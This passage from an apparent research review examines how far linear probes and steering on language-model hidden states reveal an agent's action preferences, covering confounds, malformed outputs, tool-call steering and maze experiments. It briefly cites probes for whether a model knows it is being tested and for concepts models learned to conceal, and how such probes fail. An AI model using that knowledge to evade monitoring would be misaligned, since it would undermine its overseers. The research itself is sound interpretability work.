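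This could have happened because the models tend to succeed on the same questions. They agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a signal about Gemma's success would usually predict Llama's too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, each model's own states then did modestly better than another model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. When a 32-billion-parameter model was added to the comparison, the three smaller models' own states led by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC. There was still no advantage on maths questions.

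Testing only on disagreements puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If a probe on Gemma's states has partly learned to detect Gemma's success, it will tend to be wrong about Llama on these questions. But this can happen only if Gemma's states contain something specific to Gemma, so the result is still evidence that some of the information is private to a model.

These probes predict whether an answer will be correct, and a preference for an action could be more or less model-specific than correctness is. Still, the result suggests that most of what a probe finds before the answer may be available from any capable reader of the same question.

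### New prompts

Testing a probe on new prompts rules out memorisation only if they are not variants of prompts it was trained on. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) corrects an earlier version of the study, which had reported that two readouts could tell which of two replies a person preferred with 95.2% and 84.5% accuracy. The first readout's test always showed the preferred reply first, and the readout had learned to favour the first reply. The second was tested on examples from pairs it had been trained on. When both orders were scored and each pair was kept entirely in training or testing, accuracy fell to 64.7% and 61.5%. An equivalent test for an agent would keep all variants of a task on the same side of the train-test split.

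A probe can score well on new prompts by detecting a cue they share with the training prompts. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive questions, and it was 100% accurate on held-out questions. But each type came from a different benchmark, so the probe only had to recognise the benchmark. When the researchers removed the linear effects of benchmark, number of options and response length from the hidden states, accuracy fell to chance.

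Sahoo and colleagues' dataset can't show whether the probe detected reasoning type or only format, so their conclusion that it detected only format is too strong. Benchmark and reasoning type matched one to one, so removing information about one would have removed information about the other even if the model did represent reasoning types. A tool-use dataset has the same flaw if the requests that need a tool come from one source and the rest from another.

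Correlations in the training data can also affect what a probe measures without lowering its accuracy. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B to distinguish biographies of surgeons from those of nurses, in data where most surgeons were men and most nurses women. Dozens of probes had nearly the same AUROC, about 0.998, but changing only the person's gender in the text moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two professions, depending on the probe. Training on data without the correlation largely removed the effect. A researcher could edit an agent's prompts in the same way, for example by making a request longer without changing which action the model takes, and check that the probe's score doesn't change.

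### Looking for a path the model did not take

Sion combined many of these controls in *Before the Choice* and chose a probe target that was hard to infer from the model's answer. Gemma-4-31B was given a description of a small network of states and replied with one letter, A or B, to choose its first action. Each action led down a separate branch towards a reward. Sion tested whether a probe on the model's hidden state just before that letter could identify a network state two steps along the branch the model rejected.

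Sion had to abandon an easier target, the last state on the rejected branch, before training any probes. That state had the lowest reward in the prompt in all 300 trial networks, so a program could have found it by comparing the rewards.

The main test used pairs of networks in which the rejected branch changed but the best action stayed the same. The probe chose among six states and had to be right for both networks, which would happen by chance about 1/6 × 1/6 = 2.8% of the time. Sion fixed the probe and the criteria in advance, then tested the probe once on 293 new pairs. The probe failed, scoring 2.0%, which is no better than chance. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's observed choice scored 19.5%, so even this carefully chosen target could be partly recovered from simple cues.

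The probe compared the hidden state with a fixed vector for each state's name. Further tests showed that it couldn't reliably identify even names stated outright in the prompt. In the first follow-up, Sion replaced the fixed vectors with hidden states recorded as the model read each name. Accuracy on pairs rose to 0.688, but a decoder could take a shortcut. Only two states lay two steps from the start, one on each branch, so a decoder could identify the one on the chosen branch and pick the other. A decoder built to do this scored 0.818.

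The second follow-up removed the shortcut by splitting the rejected branch into two paths, B and C. In one network, B led to a reward and C to a dead end. In its twin, C led to the reward and B to the dead end. The names and the model's choice were the same in both networks. The vectors K(B) and K(C) were also each the same in both networks, because they were recorded as the model read the names, before it reached the lines that differed.

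This design puts a strict limit on decoders whose inputs don't change. Suppose a decoder g receives only the model's choice a*, the two candidates and their vectors:

g(a*, {B, C}, K(B), K(C))

g receives the same inputs for both networks, so it must give the same answer for both. The right answer is B for one network and C for the other, so g can be right at most once per pair and its accuracy can't exceed 0.5. Guessing at random doesn't raise this limit on average. A predictor that reliably scores above 0.5 must therefore use the hidden state recorded before the answer. Even such a score wouldn't prove that the model had considered the rejected path, since the prompts differ and the hidden state could reflect that difference in some other way.

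The probe scored 0.521 (p = 0.18), which is no detectable advantage. It did identify the first state on the chosen branch among twelve candidates with 88.6% accuracy, and the path that continued the chosen branch with 75.6% accuracy. In an earlier round, the probe scored 0.479 on the rejected path, but it failed the twelve-candidate check, with 39.9% accuracy against a required 80%, so Sion called that round inconclusive.

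A failed detection is evidence only about the probe and the cases tested. The 0.521 is more informative than the 0.479 because it came from a probe that had passed its checks, but a different probe might still find the rejected path. The readout method can make a large difference. In Nadaf's first-letter task, applying Gemma's own output matrix to its intermediate hidden states found the right letter only 8.1% of the time, even with ten guesses, whereas the neural-network probe reached 91.2%.

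Sion's design could also test whether a probe reads an agent's choice. The researcher would write pairs of prompts with the same question and tools, but state in one prompt of each pair that the calculator is out of service. If the model calls the calculator in one case and searches in the other, a baseline that uses only the question and the tools' names can't exceed 50% accuracy. A classifier that reads the whole prompt could, so the probe would still need to be compared with one.

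### Malformed answers come without labels

All of these controls require knowing which action the model took, which a malformed answer doesn't show. Kirin excluded runs with malformed answers. About a quarter of Ouro-RLTT's answers to the logic puzzles couldn't be parsed, usually because the model ran out of tokens on harder puzzles. For a related model, 46% couldn't be parsed.

Sion used forced answers instead, comparing the logits of A and B even when the model's most probable first token was neither. In the development data, excluding networks with misleading rewards, the model would have begun 75 replies with "To". Sion kept the 37 in which the forced choice was also the best action. Forcing an answer gives every run a label, but the label is itself a readout and may differ from what the model would have chosen after "To". Because Sion kept only correct choices, the results also don't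 cover runs in which the model preferred a bad action.

An alternative is to train a probe on well-formed runs and apply it to malformed ones, but the two groups may differ in how often the model favours each action. Suppose that on one kind of request a model favours calling a tool in 500 runs and answering directly in another 500. Its tool calls are well-formed 20% of the time and its direct answers 80% of the time.

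The 500 well-formed runs then contain 100 tool calls, so a probe trained on them learns that this kind of request leads to a tool call 20% of the time. But the model favoured a tool in 400 of the 500 malformed runs, or 80%. The probe would greatly underestimate how often the model favoured a tool in those runs, and testing it on well-formed runs would not reveal the error.

If f_T and f_D are the shares of tool calls and direct answers that are well-formed, and "odds" means the odds of favouring a tool for a given hidden state, then

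- odds in well-formed runs = overall odds × f_T / f_D
- odds in malformed runs = overall odds × (1 − f_T) / (1 − f_D)

When f_T and f_D don't vary with the kind of request, the error is a constant factor. The probe's probabilities are wrong, but it still ranks requests correctly by how likely they are to lead to a tool call. When long or difficult requests cause more formatting failures, as they did for Kirin, the ranking can also be wrong.

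### Testing the same decisions in two formats

Researchers can get around the missing labels by presenting each decision in two formats, one that the model writes reliably and one that it usually gets wrong. The easy format might ask for a single letter, and the hard one for a strict JSON object after a passage of reasoning. The researchers run every decision many times in the easy format and record the actions. They train a probe to predict those actions from the easy-format hidden states for half of the decisions. They then apply the probe, unchanged, to the hard-format hidden states for the other half and check its predictions against the easy-format actions recorded for those same decisions.

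No published study appears to have done this with a format that the model can't write. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) came nearest in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. They asked models of 7 to 14 billion parameters whether a proposed answer was correct. They trained a readout on the hidden states from prompts that required a "Yes" or "No" reply, then used it on prompts that required a letter or a sentence. On average, its AUROC was within 0.009 of that of a readout trained on the new format.

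The same readout did much worse when the instruction changed so that "No" meant correct. Its AUROC was 0.640, compared with 0.805 for a readout trained under that instruction. Removing the directions in which hidden states shift when only the instruction changes raised the original readout's AUROC to 0.781. A probe can therefore fail in a new format even though the hidden states still contain the information.

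These models could write every format in the experiment. The labels recorded whether the proposed answer was correct, so the readout did not have to match the model's own judgment. Much of the signal was also present before the prompt asked whether the answer was correct, when the readout had an AUROC of 0.741, compared with 0.818 immediately before the reply.

Other studies give mixed evidence on how well a probe would transfer to a format the model can't write. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), probes for concepts that models had learned to conceal, including one for refusals, transferred between kinds of prompt. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that a probe for whether a model is being tested misclassified 94.5% of ordinary requests once they were rewritten in a benchmark's format. Training the probe on both test and ordinary requests,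 each in both formats, reduced this to 7.2%. The equivalent for an agent would be to train the probe on hidden states from both the easy format and the one the model can't write, using the easy format's actions as labels for both.

Those borrowed labels could be wrong, because format instructions can change which action a model favours, as they did for Claude Sonnet 5 in the planning experiment. A researcher could check the labels against the few hard-format answers that parse and the malformed ones whose choice is clear to a reader, although neither group is a random sample.

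A probe that transfers well between formats may still be reading the prompt rather than the model's choice. The leap-year question contains the same dates in both formats, so a probe that responds to dates would transfer perfectly. The test therefore also needs the text-only and other-model baselines. The most informative decisions would be those where two models reliably take different actions in the easy format. If a probe could predict each model's own action on those decisions in the format neither can write, the prompt alone would be a poor explanation.

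## Are choosing an action and formatting it separate inside the model?

Testing the same decisions in an easy format and a hard one works only if the model favours the same actions in both. We could safely assume this if the model chose an action in one step and formatted it in another. A malformed answer could then mean that only the formatting failed, with the choice still intact in the hidden states.

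Whether the two steps are separate depends on what happens when one of them changes. Suppose an agent that replies with a single letter favours "calculate" in 80% of runs, "search" in 15% and "answer" in 5%. If choosing and formatting are separate, two things should hold:

- **A new format leaves the choice alone.** When the agent has to write a JSON object instead, the actions it favours should still split 80, 15 and 5, even if many of the objects are broken.
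- **A new choice leaves the format intact.** If a researcher alters the hidden states so that the agent favours "search", it should write `{"action": "search"}` about as reliably as it does when it favours searching anyway.

Even if the model chooses an action and formats it in separate steps, formatting can fail more often for some actions than for others. A tool call with five arguments, for example, is harder to write correctly than a direct answer.

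### Changing the choice while the format stays fixed

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* comes closest to testing whether changing the model's choice of tool leaves the format intact. In its main experiment, the prompt listed 15 tools and a request, and the software began the reply with a JSON opening, so the next token had to start a tool's name. To switch the call from tool A to tool B, the researchers steered the model with the average hidden state for tool B's example requests minus the average for tool A's.

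Across eight instruction-tuned models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering made the models name tool b in 56% to 78% of the 210 ordered pairs, compared with at most 1% without steering.

Many of the failures came from the tools' names. Four names started with the token "get", including "get_weather" and "get_news". The researchers steered only the last layer at the last prompt token, which can change only the first token of the name. When they steered from one "get" tool to another, the model wrote "get" and then completed the original name. At most 165 of the 210 pairs could switch under this limit, and the models switched 72% to 99% of those.

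The rest of the call often changed to fit the new tool. When steering replaced a weather call with a search, Gemma 3 4B changed the argument from "Tokyo" to "weather in Tokyo" and put it in the field that the search tool used. But supplying the new name without steering produced similar changes, so the name alone may explain the new arguments. Some steered calls made little sense. For example, a request to translate "hello" became a request to play a song called "hello".

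This is good evidence that the choice among tools can change while the opening of the call stays the same. However, the software wrote that opening, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the steered models would have kept to the format unaided. The researchers also tried to steer Gemma 3 4B between JSON and plain text, but all ten attempts failed. Ten attempts on one model are weak evidence about whether some other method would work.

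The Gemma base models called tools poorly even when the software began the JSON for them. A readout of their hidden states identified the right tool, but a text classifier that saw only the request did about as well. The hidden states may therefore have reflected only the topic of the request, rather than a choice the models could not express for some reason other than format.

### What the model represents and what it answers

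In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions given to models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families and looked for what stayed the same. The models did five yes-or-no tasks of 5,000 items each, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical or a scenario was plausible. The instruction came before the text to be judged, came after it, or was replaced by four solved examples.

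Linear probes then predicted the correct judgment from hidden states averaged over the tokens of either the text or the output.

| | Text being judged | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest spread in probe accuracy across the three prompts | 0.7 points | 2.2 points |
| Rank correlation between probe accuracy and the accuracy of written answers | −0.15 | 0.62 |

When the text comes before the instruction, the text's hidden states can't depend on the instruction. The probes did about as well in the other versions, so the instruction apparently had little effect on this information even when it could have.

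Waldis and colleagues tested this further by blocking attention, the mechanism through which one position uses information from others. When they blocked all later positions from attending to the instruction, the accuracy of the written answers fell by 58.0 points, but probe accuracy fell by only 0.8 points on the text and 3.0 on the output. When they blocked only the text from attending to the instruction, the accuracy of the written answers fell by 4.0 points.

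The 58-point drop is too large to come only from worse judgment. Accuracy fell from about 66% to about 8%, whereas guessing between "yes" and "no" would score around 50%. Most of the replies were therefore probably neither word, and exact-match grading counted them as wrong. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have lost cues about the output format, and they treat the drop as an upper bound on the effect they wanted to measure. This flaw makes the result relevant to malformed answers, because the probes found nearly the same information as before even though the models had apparently lost the required format.

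Changing the answer words had a similar effect. The researchers asked for "no" where "yes" had been correct, or for "apple" and "banana" instead of "yes" and "no". These changes reduced written accuracy by up to 20.9 points but barely affected the probes.

These results separate what a model represents about a text from what it answers, not a choice of action from its format. The probes looked for the correct judgment, but the models wrote the correct answer only about two thirds of the time. The information that stayed stable across prompts did not track how well the models answered. The hidden states at the output did, but they varied more with the prompt. If anything here resembles a preference among actions, it is these output states, which the instructions affected.

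The correlation of 0.62 may also arise partly because hidden states at the output tokens presumably encode the "yes" or "no" that the model has just written. Consistent with this, the probes matched the written answers best in early layers, where a hidden state still largely reflects its own token.

When the agent is given the date question, its hidden states might represent the two dates and the leap year the same way whatever format the prompt requires. The format could still affect whether the model favours "calculate".

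### One hidden state, two output matrices

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, kept the hidden state exactly the same and changed only the output matrix, which turns it into logits. The matrix has one row **w** for each token. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model's preference between "are" and "is" depends on

margin = **h** · (**w**_are − **w**_is)

The margin is positive when "are" scores higher than "is", and negative when "is" scores higher. Suppose **h** is (2, 1). If the difference between the rows is (−1, 1), the margin is −2 + 1 = −1, so "is" scores higher. If further training changes the difference to (1, 1), the margin for the same hidden state is 2 + 1 = 3, so "are" scores higher.

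He and colleagues found such a case in Pythia-1B, an open model with published copies from different points in training. When they applied the output matrix from step 1,000 to a hidden state from the same step, "is" scored higher than "are", but the matrix from the end of training reversed that order. Over a set of similar sentences, using the final matrix raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%.

The gap was even clearer in the 6.9-billion-parameter version. By step 512, a probe could tell almost perfectly from the hidden states whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's accuracy at choosing between the two verb forms was still at chance, both with its own output matrix and with the best of the matrices from intermediate checkpoints.

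The improvement in Pythia-1B is less conclusive. When He and colleagues rotated the final matrix to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The gain depended on how the final matrix was oriented, so it doesn't cleanly measure what the early matrix lacked.

This kind of gap also occurs mostly early in training. Pythia's output matrix reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining. After that, a checkpoint's own matrix or a neighbouring one decoded its hidden states best, so an undeveloped output matrix is unlikely to cause malformed answers in a finished model. More generally, a hidden state has a preference between words only relative to a way of decoding it, since the same state favoured "is" or "are" depending on the matrix used.

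### A direction for following instructions

If formatting were a separate step, hidden states might show in advance whether it would succeed. In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) found this kind of signal in older open models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Phi-3 families. Before the model had written anything, they used trained probes to predict whether its reply would obey a simple instruction, such as to include or avoid certain keywords.

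The probes had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 on tasks not in the training data, but only 0.50 to 0.56, close to chance, on new types of instruction. There was apparently no general signal for obeying instructions. A probe that predicts whether a model will avoid a forbidden word probably can't predict whether it will write valid JSON, so a researcher would have to train a separate probe on JSON failures.

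The poster for the same study, *Do LLMs know internally when they follow or do not follow instructions?* (2025), also reports a steering test. Heo and colleagues moved the hidden states at the last layer along the probe's direction before the reply began:

| Instructions followed (%) | Original | Steered | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57 | 59 | 55 |
| Llama 2 13B | 61 | 65 | 54 |
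| Mistral 7B | 58 | 64 | 56 |
| Phi-3-mini | 71 | 74 | 63 |

The steered models followed more instructions, and their replies were at least as good at the task. This is roughly what we would expect if choosing an action and formatting it were separate. But two equally good replies can contain different choices, so a version of this experiment for agents would need to check that the steered model still names the same action as the unsteered one.

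The gains are small, and Heo and colleagues tested the steering on the same dataset used to train the probe that supplied the direction. With separate training and test data, the results were similar but slightly worse. The direction was also more closely related to a prompt's wording than to the difficulty of the task or the instruction, so it may reflect which phrasings a model tends to obey rather than a separate formatting step.

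### When the decision is the first token of the format

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* provides the strongest evidence against a clean separation between choosing an action and formatting it. The paper studied Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. In this setting, the model starts every tool call with a special marker token and every direct answer with ordinary text, so the first token shows whether the model is calling a tool.

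The researchers wrote pairs of coding prompts that differed in a single verb. The model started a call to a file-writing tool when told to "save" a function body in a file, but replied in text when told to "explore" the same function body. The researchers kept only the 500 pairs in which the verb had this effect, and used 300 to find the mechanism and 200 to test it.

They located the decision with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into the matching position of another and lets the model continue from there. They copied the hidden state at the last prompt token from a run with an action verb, such as "save", into the run with an analysis verb, such as "explore". At layer 24 of 36, this made the model begin a tool call on every analysis prompt in the test set. They then subtracted the analysis state from the action state in each of the 300 training pairs and averaged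 the differences to get a tool-call vector, **μ**.

Adding **μ** at layer 24 made the model open a call on 100% of the analysis prompts, up from 0%. Subtracting it from the action prompts lowered the share from 100% to 0%.

The vector came entirely from coding prompts, but it also worked elsewhere:

| Calls changed in Qwen3-8B (%) | Suppressed by subtracting | Induced by adding |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, database queries and email | 100 | 100 |
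| Multi-turn tasks (τ²-Bench) | 36.7 | 70.0 |
| Multi-turn tasks, random vector of the same length | 1.5 | 0.0 |

For the three new tools, the researchers kept the vector's direction but adjusted its length. They used the vector unchanged in the multi-turn tasks, which came from a benchmark of long agent conversations. Across seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, each with its own vector, subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% to 97.0% of calls in these conversations, and adding it induced calls on 7.5% to 92.0% of turns. The weaker effect isn't surprising, since these prompts contained 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and offered 16 to 43 tools.

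The vector also represents more than the verb in the request. When asked to "review" something, the model called a file-writing tool only 4% of the time, but it called a tool for submitting reviews 100% of the time. The decision therefore depends on how the request relates to the available actions, as we would expect of a preference among actions.

So far, this looks like a choice that the model represents separately and then writes down. But all these tests kept the model's usual call format. The researchers next removed parts of the prompt to find out where the tendency to call a tool came from. Besides the request, the prompt contained role instructions, a description of the tool and a template showing how to write a call. They measured the probability that the reply would start with the marker on 200 tasks, using either analysis verbs or neutral ones such as "handle" and "process":

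| Prompt contains | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool description and format template | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| Role and tool description | 0.0000006 | 0.0000000008 |
| Role and format template | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Format template only | 1.000 | 0.995 |

With only the format template, the model was almost certain to open a tool call, even when the request was to discuss code and the prompt described no tool to call. Without the template, it almost never opened one. The tool description made the model more selective, reducing the probability of opening a call on analysis requests from 0.411 to 0.004.

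In the later layers, the components that turn the decision into a token also respond to the prompt's formatting. Three attention heads, components that gather information from other positions, attended more to the format template when the prompt had an action verb, and they raised the marker's logit. Adding **μ** at layer 24 to an analysis prompt brought their contribution close to its level for an action prompt. The researchers also isolated a pattern of activity in layer 34 that responds to the boundaries of tool descriptions. Setting it to its action-prompt value made the model open a call on 37.0% of analysis prompts, compared with 6.5% for a control pattern.

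The probabilities may be near zero without the template because the template is the part of the prompt that introduces the marker. Without it, the model might have written a call as plain JSON or code, which the measurement would have counted as no call. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model no longer favoured calling a tool or would have called it in another notation.

The results with the template alone are harder to explain this way, because the marker was available both there and in the full prompt. The model opened calls even when it had no tool to call, so the high probability can't reflect a preference for a particular tool. It seems to reflect a tendency to start writing in the template's format.

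The transfer tests changed the tool, the request and the length of the conversation, but not the notation. A direct test would add the same vector to prompts that require a different notation. If the model then opened a call in the new notation, the vector would represent a decision that doesn't depend on the marker. If it produced the old marker or ordinary text, the vector would at least partly represent the format.

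### Changing the format can change the preference

In a model like Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, choosing to call a tool and starting to write in the call format are the same event. Rewriting the format template changes the probabilities of the first token, which changes how strongly the model favours calling a tool over answering directly. If the model calls tools less often under the new template, formatting errors may not be the cause.

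Where the choice appears depends on the format. In the date example, it appears only at the action's name, so a reply that starts with "The" breaks the format without choosing an action. When Qwen3-8B's reply starts with "The", that counts as choosing to answer directly, at least as measured by the first token.

Reasoning can also separate the choice of action from the format marker. If Sun and colleagues' Llama models did favour the tool calls they wrote that they would make, they had chosen an action without starting its format. Esakkiraja and colleagues also changed tool decisions by steering models that reason before they act. The first-token results may therefore not apply to agents that write a long passage before each action.

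Errors later in a call are a different problem. A model may open a call, name the calculator and then leave out a bracket. The probability of a valid call to tool a is a product of three factors:

P(valid call to a) = P(call opens) × P(a | call opens) × P(rest is valid | call to a opens)

The first two factors describe the choice, and the last describes whether the model can write the call correctly. Suppose two agents have only a calculator. One opens a call in 50% of runs and completes 90% of its calls correctly, while the other opens a call in 90% of runs and completes 50% correctly. Both produce valid calls in 45% of runs, although the second agent chooses the calculator much more often. A format with more brackets might lower the last factor without changing the other two, as separation requires.

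If the JSON breaks after the tool's name, a person can usually read the choice in the text without a probe. If the call never opens, the text may not show whether the model favoured a direct answer or failed to start the format. Prefilling the marker that opens the call won't resolve this, because it forces the call to open.

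## Does the information that can be read out drive the action?

A probe on an agent's hidden states might return "calculate" even though the agent never opens a tool call. The hidden states would then contain information correlated with calculating. But if the model doesn't use that information to choose its action, the probe may have found something other than a preference.

A probe can predict the model's action from information that doesn't affect it, because the probe and the model can weigh the same values differently. Suppose, for simplicity, that the last hidden state consists of two values, h₁ and h₂. The model favours "calculate" over "answer" whenever h₁ is positive, while h₂ is high when the request contains large numbers. Large numbers usually lead to a calculation, so a probe that uses only h₂ predicts the action well, even though changing h₂ has no effect on what the model does.

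To test whether a signal affects the action, researchers change it and let the rest of the model run. They can remove the signal by subtracting the part of the hidden state **h** that lies along its direction. For a direction **v** of length 1, this replaces **h** with **h** − (**v** · **h**)**v**. They can also use patching or steering, as in the tool-call experiments.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, express the effect of patching as a share of a natural difference in behaviour. They take two prompts on which the model behaves differently and copy a feature's value from each into the other:

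- share installed = (rise in the behaviour after copying the high prompt's value into the low one) / natural difference
- share removed = (fall in the behaviour after copying the low prompt's value into the high one) / natural difference

Suppose a model calls a calculator on 80% of requests with large numbers and 20% of other requests. If copying a feature's value from the large-number requests into the others raises their call rate to 50%, the share installed is 30 / 60 = 0.5. If copying in the opposite direction lowers the call rate on large-number requests to 74%, the share removed is only 6 / 60 = 0.1. Both shares were about 0.95 for a set of 147 features that helps a small model choose between singular and plural verbs, so these tests can identify information that a model relies on.

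### Do an agent's moves fit its beliefs?

In their maze experiment, Okcu and colleagues looked for such a link in an agent. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid. Each prompt showed the whole grid and whether the agent held the key, but none of its earlier moves.

To judge whether a move fitted the model's own view of the maze, Okcu and colleagues needed two estimates. They trained probes for the agent's position, the key and the door, and combined the results into a belief q, which gives every possible state of the maze a probability. They also estimated how much the model valued each state by finding the values g that best explained its moves. The belief-action gap, R, compares the model's move a with the best move under these estimates:

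R = max over a′ of E_q[g(state after a′)] − E_q[g(state after a)]

E_q is the average over possible states, weighted by the belief. R is therefore the expected value of the best single move minus the expected value of the move the model made. In the paper's worked example, moving up has an expected value of 3.95 and moving right has 2.47, so R is 1.48 for an agent that moves right.

Reasoning made the model's moves fit its estimated beliefs better. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the two was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The beliefs became less precise, however. In maze states outside the training data, the probe identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and 13.1% afterwards.

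The smaller gap after reasoning is weaker evidence than it seems, because Okcu and colleagues fitted the values to the model's own moves, using one set for moves made without reasoning and another for moves made after it. In new states, the first set predicted 29.2% of moves and the second predicted 45.2%, while random guessing would get 25%. Values that fit the moves poorly can produce a large gap even if the agent acts on its beliefs, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the second set fits better.

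A control experiment in a four-room maze more clearly separates the information available in the hidden states from the agent's preference. Okcu and colleagues trained readouts on the same hidden states, which predicted moves with 96.0% accuracy when trained on optimal moves but only 45.4% when trained on the agent's moves. Some difference is unsurprising, since the best move depends only on the state, while an agent's moves can vary between runs. But the high accuracy of the readout trained on optimal moves doesn't show which move the agent preferred.

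### When does the preference settle?

Okcu and colleagues used forced answers to track the preference through 1,276 decisions, at up to 80 points in each. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 early in the reasoning to 0.92 near the end. The rise was almost the same at points where the reasoning had not yet mentioned a candidate move, so the forced answers weren't just repeating the text.

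Commitment here means the point after which the model's top move never changed again. In the median decision, the model committed 49% of the way through its reasoning. It changed its top move six times on average before committing. At the last point tested, the forced answer matched the written move in all 1,276 decisions. This supports using forced answers when a model is about to act, although every decision in this sample ended in a readable move.

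We can tell when the model committed to a move only in hindsight, because a strong forced answer partway through the reasoning doesn't guarantee that the preference has settled. Even after the eventual move had reached a probability above 0.9, the model switched away from it, at least temporarily, in 8.9% of cases.

Most changes in the model's preferred move did not come from corrected beliefs. Okcu and colleagues asked the model six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door at points throughout its reasoning in 46 decisions. The preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of any of the six answers changed only 14 of those times. All six answers remained correct in 66 of the 161 changes from an optimal move to a suboptimal one.

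### Changing the text or the hidden states

Okcu and colleagues then tested what could change the preferred move. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. In 396 such pairs, the forced answers mostly favored the move from the transplanted reasoning. Its average probability was 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where they cut the reasoning, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move from the prompt's original decision.

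A single sentence could also change the preference. When the researchers added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, that choice became the top move in every case where the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the top move in only 9.6% of cases.

Editing the hidden states had much less effect. The researchers edited the states at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning because a readout there predicted how strongly the model favoured one move over the others. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the measured strength, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. But steering towards a particular move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering with a random vector. Replacing the entire 12-token state with one from another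 decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

The comparison is uneven because the transplants replaced all the reasoning up to that point, while the hidden-state edits usually left hundreds of earlier tokens for the model to draw on. The added sentence also named the desired move. The readout predicted how settled the preference was, not which move the model preferred, so it gave little reason to expect that edits there would control the choice. Okcu and colleagues limit their conclusion to the edits they tried, and note that they had no steering direction already shown to work in this model for comparison.

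### Hazards that a probe detects but the model misses

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden states could be used to correct a model's mistakes. Two models read 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard that required action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. A program searched the models' replies for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor".

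By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). A probe on its hidden states distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call the difference a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. However, the detection rate and AUROC are different measures, so the difference between them is not meaningful.

Much of the gap came from the parser, because the model often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which was not on the list of phrases. A refined parser raised the detection rate to 73%, or 105 hazards, so about half of the 79 replies counted as misses did recommend action.

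The probe's high score also doesn't show that the model had recognised the hazards. Doctors wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazardous ones but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones. A classifier that identified only whether a doctor had written the case would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe already reached 0.964 at the earliest layer, where hidden states still largely reflect individual words. A text-only baseline would show how much of the 0.982 came from the wording.

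Basu and colleagues tried several ways of correcting the answers, and counted both the missed hazards that each one fixed and the correct detections that it lost:

| Intervention | Misses fixed | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features set to typical values | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
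| Qwen: vector added at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector added at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector added at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector added at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Steerling-8B has a built-in layer of named medical concepts that researchers can adjust. Its best result came from switching hazard concepts off, but random concepts did about as well, so the edits probably just disturbed the model. In Qwen, changing either the hazard features or random features had no effect on any classification, so the edits were too weak to show whether the model uses the hazard features.

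The most successful method added a vector equal to the average hidden state for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones. At strength 10 it fixed 19 misses and lost 4 detections. But the original parser decided which hazards counted as detected, so the vector may partly have captured the difference between phrases like "call your doctor" and "contact the patient's healthcare provider". Some of the 19 corrections may therefore be changes in wording rather than better medical decisions.

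### When "yes" or "no" gives the wrong answer

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, looked for a similar gap on questions about cause and effect. Their main test had 80 questions in which the prompt contradicted common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Separately, they trained a probe on questions that agreed with common sense.

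Across eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe was at least 96.9% accurate on the 80 questions, while the models' yes-or-no answers were 35.0% to 52.5% accurate. A control probe trained on shuffled labels did much worse. But Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the correct label in this test was partly tied to the question's format, so the probe could have succeeded without representing cause and effect.

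In one test on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, they therefore removed causal verbs from 20 questions where the evidence supported a direct cause, and added the phrase "a causes b" to another 20 where the evidence contradicted it. The probe was right every time, while the model's yes-or-no answers were right about half the time. This is good evidence that the probe was not just detecting causal words.

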